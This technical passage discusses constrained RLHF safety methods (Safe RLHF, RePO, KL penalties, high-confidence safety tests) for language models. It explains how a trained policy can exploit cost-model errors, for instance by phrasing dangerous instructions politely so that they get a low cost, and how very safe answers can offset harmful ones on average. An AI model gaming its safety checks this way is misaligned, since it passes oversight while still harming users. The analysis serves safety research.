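The 75/25 mixture is therefore feasible and earns more reward than the new optimal policy. It would count as tempting if "tempting" still meant only "higher reward than the optimal policy". To restore the rule that every tempting policy is infeasible, we have to use J instead of reward in both definitions. An operator therefore can't conclude from an unusually high helpfulness score that the model breaks the limit, because it may only have moved further from the reference model.

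In a tempting problem, the optimal policy still uses its whole limit after this change. The J of a mixture of two policies is at least the weighted average of their J values, so mixing some of a tempting policy into a policy that is below the limit still improves it.

The penalty also removes a difficulty with multipliers. For the robot, many mixtures tied at the right multiplier, and only one of them was optimal. Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization*, show that with the KL penalty, each multiplier λ has exactly one best policy. In the notation used here, its probabilities are proportional to

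π_ref(y|x) × exp((R(x,y) − λC(x,y))/β)

For the three answers, the right multiplier is about 0.67, and the formula gives the 15/56/29 split directly. Huang and colleagues therefore estimate the multiplier from scored answers of the reference model, then train the language model once. *Safe RLHF* instead alternates between updating the model and updating the multiplier, a process that may never converge. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) calls it an open question how to guarantee that the final policy of such updates converges, and proposes a method whose final policy does. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the language model unchanged and applies the trade-off between reward and cost only while the model generates answers.

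The formula never gives a probability of zero to an answer that the reference model might give, so if the reference model gives harmful answers, the new model can still give them too. In the first round of Safe RLHF, the penalty pulled the new model back towards the reference model, Alpaca-7B, which gave harmful answers more than half the time. Later rounds used the model from the previous round as the reference.

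Dai and colleagues also subtract half of the penalty from the reward and add the other half to the cost. If we work through their formulas, the weight of the penalty relative to the reward is (1+λ)β/2, so it changes with the multiplier λ. The designer sets β but doesn't directly choose how closely the final model has to follow the reference.

### Harm that the cost model misses

A language model can satisfy the limit according to the cost model and still be harmful, because the cost model makes mistakes. In the final round of Safe RLHF, the cost model classified 85.88% of test answers correctly as safe or unsafe, and it correctly identified the more harmful of two answers 74% of the time. Human judgement is also uncertain, since crowdworkers agreed with one another on safety only 66.5% of the time.

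Training can make these errors more important, because it favours answers whose cost the model underestimates. Suppose we add a fourth answer to the three-answer example, with the same dangerous instructions in polite language. Its reward is 9 and its true cost is 10, but the cost model gives it a cost of 1. Without the KL penalty, the optimal policy under a limit of 4 gives the polite answer two thirds of the time and the openly dangerous one the rest of the time. Its average cost is 4 according to the cost model, but every answer it gives is dangerous. The KL penalty helps somewhat if the reference model rarely gives the polite answer.

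The results of Peng and colleagues may contain an example of this. On Alpaca-7B, the cost model rates Safe RLHF as safer than SACPO, while GPT-4 rates SACPO as safer. Safe RLHF trains against a cost model and SACPO doesn't, so the cost model may overestimate the safety of the answers that Safe RLHF produces. The evidence is weak, because GPT-4 judged answers to largely different prompts, and the ranking didn't reverse on Llama3.2-3B.

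Such errors carry over to later papers that reuse a cost model. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still measures harm with a model released by Dai's team. In the original tests, the unified cost model, trained on data from all three rounds, classified 85.83% of answers correctly.

Comparisons alone also can't determine where zero lies. As Huang and colleagues point out, adding the same number to the scores of all answers to one prompt leaves every predicted preference unchanged. But it changes the average score, so it can determine whether a language model is feasible. The safe and unsafe labels in Safe RLHF reduce this problem by tying zero to human judgements. Huang and colleagues avoid it by requiring the new model to be safer than the reference model by a chosen margin. This works because the added numbers cancel out when both models answer the same prompts.

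### When safe answers pay for harmful ones

Negative costs create a further problem. The robot's costs were never negative, so a limit on its average cost also restricted how often it could have a trip with a very high cost. In Safe RLHF, an extremely safe answer has a large negative cost and can offset a harmful one in the average. Peng and colleagues call this safety compensation.

Their example has two prompts, with answers that have costs of −10 and 5. The average cost of −2.5 is within a limit of 0, even though the second answer is harmful. We can add rewards to see what an optimal policy would do. Suppose half of all users ask for a bread recipe and half ask how to break into a house.

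| Prompt and answer | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Bread: recipe | 5 | −10 |
| Burglary: refusal | 1 | −4 |
| Burglary: instructions | 8 | 5 |

A model that always gives burglary instructions has an average reward of 6.5, compared with 3 for a model that refuses. The first model is feasible and has the highest possible reward, so it is optimal and the problem has no tempting policies. If the limit applied to every answer, only the refusing model would be feasible, and the first model would be tempting.

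The mix of prompts also affects how much harm the limit allows. If only a quarter of users ask about burglary, the answers they get could have an average cost of 30. A developer who adds harmless prompts to the training data can therefore loosen the limit on harmful answers without changing κ.

The Safe RLHF version of Llama3.2-3B shows the effect in practice. Its average cost of −6.92 is far below the limit of 0, but the cost model itself classifies 23% of its answers as unsafe.

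RePO, short for rectified policy optimization, replaces each cost with max(C, 0) before averaging and requires the average to be zero. Safe answers then count as zero however safe they are, so they can't offset unsafe ones. In the burglary example, the average rises from −2.5 to 2.5, which breaks the limit. When an answer is already safe, training works only to raise its reward, and when an answer is unsafe, training lowers its cost while still taking its reward into account. The penalty weight grows with every violation and never falls, although Peng and colleagues cap it in practice.

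No ordinary language model can meet this limit exactly if harmful answers exist, because it gives every possible answer some probability. RePO can still reduce violations. On Llama3.2-3B, 8.5% of answers were unsafe with RePO, compared with 23.3% with Safe RLHF. Peng and colleagues present the comparison as a test of the rectified cost alone. This is reasonable for Llama3.2-3B, where they trained both versions, but less so for Alpaca-7B, where they used a Safe RLHF model that its developers had already released.

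Surprisingly, RePO also earned more reward in both cases. Every policy that satisfies the limit on each answer also satisfies the limit on the average, so the stricter limit can't raise the best achievable reward. Unless the KL penalty explains the difference, the Safe RLHF models were well short of optimal for their own problem. They may have fallen short because Safe RLHF keeps rewarding lower costs in answers that are already safe, while RePO doesn't.

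Two methods from 2026 also try to control more than the average cost. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) compares the whole distribution of the new model's costs with that of the reference model. It reports less harm than Safe RLHF, with competitive helpfulness. However, the constraint as printed adds up the improvements between corresponding parts of the two distributions and ignores any deterioration. Suppose the reference model has costs of −1 and 5, each half the time, and the new model has costs of −11 and 8, also each half the time. Under the constraint, the average improvement is 5, although the worst answers have become more harmful. Giving more weight to the most costly answers, which the method allows, would reduce this problem.

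Entesari and Fazlyab (2026), in *Beyond Average Safety*, study supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to copy given answers, so their results don't directly test RLHF. They want at most 5% of safety examples to get noticeably worse, meaning that the log-probability of the safe answer falls by more than 0.1. To make training possible, they replace this count with a smoother function. At the settings they use, it becomes

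E[max(Δ, 0)] ≤ 0.005

where Δ is the fall in log-probability. As in RePO, improvements on some examples can't pay for deterioration on others.

They tested this on Qwen-3.5-4B with training data that was half maths problems and half harmful answers. Ordinary fine-tuning raised maths accuracy from 17% to 63%, but also raised the share of harmful answers from 35% to 64%. With the constraint, harmful answers stayed at 36% and accuracy rose to 27%. The method largely preserved the model's safety, which was not high to begin with, but lost most of the accuracy gain from ordinary fine-tuning.

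### Testing the trained model

Even a correct limit on average cost can fail because training estimates the average from a sample. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, therefore set aside some prompts for a safety test after training. If the trained model's answers to m of these prompts have an average cost of C̄ and a standard deviation of s, it passes if

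C̄ + t × s/√m ≤ κ

where t depends on the desired confidence. For 90% confidence and a large sample, t is about 1.28. With 4,000 prompts and a standard deviation of 10, the margin is 0.2, so a model with a measured average of −0.3 passes a limit of 0 and one with −0.1 fails. If the model fails, the algorithm returns no model, and the developer can keep the old one. To make failure less likely, training uses a stricter limit with a larger margin.

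If the sample average is approximately normally distributed, the test guarantees that the algorithm has at most a 10% chance of returning an infeasible model. In 30 trials with Qwen2-1.5B, none of the returned models broke the limit. If the true failure rate were 10%, 30 trials would produce no failures about 4% of the time. But every trained model passed the test, so the trials don't show whether the test would reject an unsafe model.

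In another experiment, with Llama3.2-3B, the team tried limits of 0, −4, −7, −9 and −12, running only one trial for each. The new method met all five limits, while Safe RLHF exceeded those of −9 and −12. The printed algorithm compares the upper bound with zero instead of κ, which would be wrong for every limit except 0.

The guarantee covers only the average cost that the cost model assigns on prompts like those in the test, so it no longer holds if users start asking different questions. A model can also pass if its very safe answers offset harmful ones. The cost model in this study learned only from comparisons, not from the safe and unsafe labels, so a cost of zero has no fixed connection to what people consider harmful. A developer could avoid the offsetting and the dependence on the cost model by running the same kind of test on the share of answers that people judge unsafe.
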